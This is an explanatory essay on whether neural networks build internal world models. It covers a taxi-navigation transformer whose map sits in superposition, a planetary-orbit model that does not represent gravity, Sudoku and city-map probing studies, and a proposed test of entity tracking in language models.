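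The model navigates using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions that together represent the bearing of the destination. After they removed it, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest journeys that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

The model stores its map in superposition. It has 4,516 intersection directions, but 90% of their variance lies in 244 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48.1 degrees, far less than a right angle. As in geometric memory, the arrangement of the directions carries information. A linear function trained on some of the directions almost perfectly predicted the latitude and longitude of the other intersections, although the researchers did not show that the model uses this information. Intersections that allow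 the same moves also tend to have similar directions.

### How overlap leads to an illegal move

Two directions 48.1 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.67. Suppose the model represents the taxi's true intersection with a strength of 10. The dot product with each direction is then 10 for the true intersection and 6.7 for its neighbour. If noise adds 2 to the neighbour's reading, it rises to 8.7, which is still below 10. But if the strength falls to 4, the same noise raises the neighbour's reading to 4.7, above the true intersection's 4. If the directions were at right angles, the neighbour's reading would be only 2.

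This weakening occurs mainly in conditions that were rare in training. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from journeys whose start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated this test, 5.4% of the positions the taxi passed through came after at least 60 moves and were still at least 20 moves from the destination. These positions accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves, though they made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides. The signal for the current intersection becomes much weaker at these positions, and noise grows with the length of the ride.

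Mistaking one intersection for another is often harmless. If both allow the same moves, the next move will still be legal, and the model can use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. The model relies heavily on this record. When the researchers removed the position information from all earlier moves in rides of about 30 moves, they could identify the current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%.

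Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by type of error, then removed the noise while keeping the signal for the true intersection. The table shows how much this reduced the probability of an illegal move.

| State of the model before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Reduction after removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| An overlapping wrong intersection is most active | 25% | 80% |
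| The true intersection is most active, but others still promote illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with little overlap is most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up the ride is active | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining cases, the model had given illegal moves almost no probability, but random sampling picked one anyway. The third row limits the overlap explanation, because the signal in those cases is so weak that the taxi's apparent position may have little in common with its true one.

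The researchers also prevented some errors by adding the true intersection's direction after every move. This raised the share of test rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The method helps diagnose errors but isn't a practical fix, because someone has to supply the true position.

The compression test turned out to measure how well the model keeps track of its position over long continuations, which its designers did not intend. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could identify the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model therefore represented both routes as reaching the same place. In another experiment, the researchers used the same pairs of 12-move routes but moved the destination further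 away. The score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the most distant ones because the model lost its position during the long continuations.

Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the random-walk model is unreliable, but its errors did not show that its map is incoherent. A model can make illegal moves because its map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on a good map. Their conclusion that the map is incoherent still looks right for the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in these models, even though the trained probes in the 2024 study had read the position correctly in over 90% of cases.

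The random-walk model shows that a network can hold a connected map in superposition, with thousands of places sharing a few hundred dimensions, and that this sharing can cause its errors. But the evidence comes from one artificial environment with a fixed set of places and moves that always have the same result. The street test also ranked the wrong intersection first for nearly a quarter of streets. Good behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of the map. A smaller model trained on random walks succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides, but its map was no better by most internal measures.

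### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a different kind of world. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law has the form:

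F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

In Newton's law, the force of gravity grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. The researchers repeated the search for a force formula on five samples of solar systems and found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law from its answers every time.

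A network can predict orbits well without representing force. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so each planet followed an ellipse around its sun, and one can continue an ellipse from its shape alone. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) contrasts Kepler's geometric description with Newton's laws, and notes that the 2025 study left the reason for the transformer's failure unclear.

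In the force test, the network may also have been unable to work out the size of the force from a planet's path, whatever it had learned about gravity. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path regardless of its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. This would not explain why the network also did badly at predicting the direction of the force.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models on small sets of new questions whose answers depended only on the board, then checked whether the models gave the same answer for different games that had reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71, so learning to play had not helped. Models fine-tuned to output the board often produced one that contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the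 true board. The researchers concluded that the models tend to group positions by their legal moves. The taxi model also groups intersections by their legal moves, but it distinguishes the intersections within each group, so such grouping does not rule out a faithful map.

A faithful map in one domain is little evidence of one in another. The taxi model had to track its position to choose legal moves, whereas the orbit model could do its training task without calculating any force. Even when a task depends on the state, the network may not represent it well. The taxi models trained on shortest routes also had to track their position, but their training data was much less varied than random walks through the same streets.

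### Rows, columns and boxes

A network may also represent its world in a form that researchers don't expect. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They first looked for the board one cell at a time, as others had done with Othello, but linear probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80% of the time. In the middle layers, probes for whether a digit was already present in a particular row, column or three-by-three box were always right.

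This form suits the rules of Sudoku. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from that cell's row, column and box, which we can check by counting how many of the three contain it. If the count is 0, the digit is allowed. If the count is 3, the digit is not allowed, but we can't tell whether it is in this cell or elsewhere in the row, column and box. This is why the network could represent exactly where each digit was allowed even though the probes for individual cells made mistakes.

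Kniazev and Fijalkow then altered the three relevant directions so that a digit the network was about to place appeared already present. The network's first choice changed in 99% of cases, so it uses this representation. In the last MLP layer, they also found neurons that each detect when a certain cell has only one possible digit left, and then promote that digit. This network has both a shared model of the board and separate rules that read from it.

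### Adding new cities to a finished map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied what happens to a network's map when its world changes. He trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. He gave the networks only a code number for each city and the answers, not the coordinates.

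Networks trained on one kind of question arranged the cities differently depending on the question. The arrangements were much more similar among networks trained on two or three kinds, even when two networks shared no kind of question. When Park trained a network on all seven kinds and plotted the two main directions of variation among its city vectors, the plot resembled a world map.

He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned this network on one kind of question about them. After training on angles, the network could also answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but after training on distances it could answer only questions about distance. Combining distances with a second kind of question gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone. When the fine-tuning included distances, a probe trained on the original cities made errors nearly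 ten times as large for the new cities. The network had apparently stored these cities outside its shared map.

A network that saw the new cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their position was not the problem. Networks trained only on distances also had the least typical arrangement of cities, but Park did not find the mechanism and stresses that the link is a correlation.

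His results affect how we interpret the orbit study, which used fine-tuning to look for a world model. A network can have a shared map and still fail to use it when it learns something new, so poor answers after fine-tuning may reflect how the network learns rather than the absence of a world model.

### What would decide the question for a language model

Language models can track a changing situation in a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, wrote short stories in which characters move objects between places, then asked human readers and language models where an object ended up. The human readers were right 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the type of question. Pythia models reached human-level accuracy with 410 million weights, and two models with about 70 billion weights made almost no errors. Replacing the objects'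 names with invented words made little difference, so the models were not just guessing from where such objects are usually kept. But correct answers alone cannot show whether a model keeps a single representation of the scene or applies separate rules for interpreting sentences.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) show that a language model can represent its world without making full use of that representation. They arranged the names of fruits on a hidden grid and gave models a list of fruits visited on a random walk across it. The models then had to identify which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. The models did better when the prompt also contained solved examples with the fruits arranged differently, but probes could read the hidden grid equally well with or without these examples.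 Removing the directions that represented the grid reduced performance more when the examples were present, so the examples seem to have helped the models use a grid they already represented.

The solved examples also changed which directions in the activations represented the grid. A probe trained on prompts with examples could not read the grid from prompts without them. A probe trained on one kind of prompt may therefore miss a world model in another.

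Researchers could test the two hypotheses with stories like those of Drożdż and Heilbron by asking 20 kinds of question about each scene, such as where the key is, which room is empty, and whether someone in the kitchen could unlock the door. They would find the directions that represent the key's location using only questions about where the key is, then alter them to change that location from the kitchen to the hall. As in Davies's test for causal systematicity, all the answers that depend on the key's location should change if the model uses one shared state, but most of them should stay the same if it uses separate rules. The researchers would also need to make random changes of the same size for comparison, and prevent the model from writing out its reasoning.

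They should also test long and unusual stories, where the model is more likely to make mistakes, and try the repair that worked on the taxi model. If restoring the correct location in the activations also corrects the answers, the model had lost track of the key but could still use its location. If the answers stay wrong, the model may be relying on rules that do not use the location at all. The result could well differ between kinds of question, as it would if the model had a shared picture of where things are but separate rules for what people can do with them.
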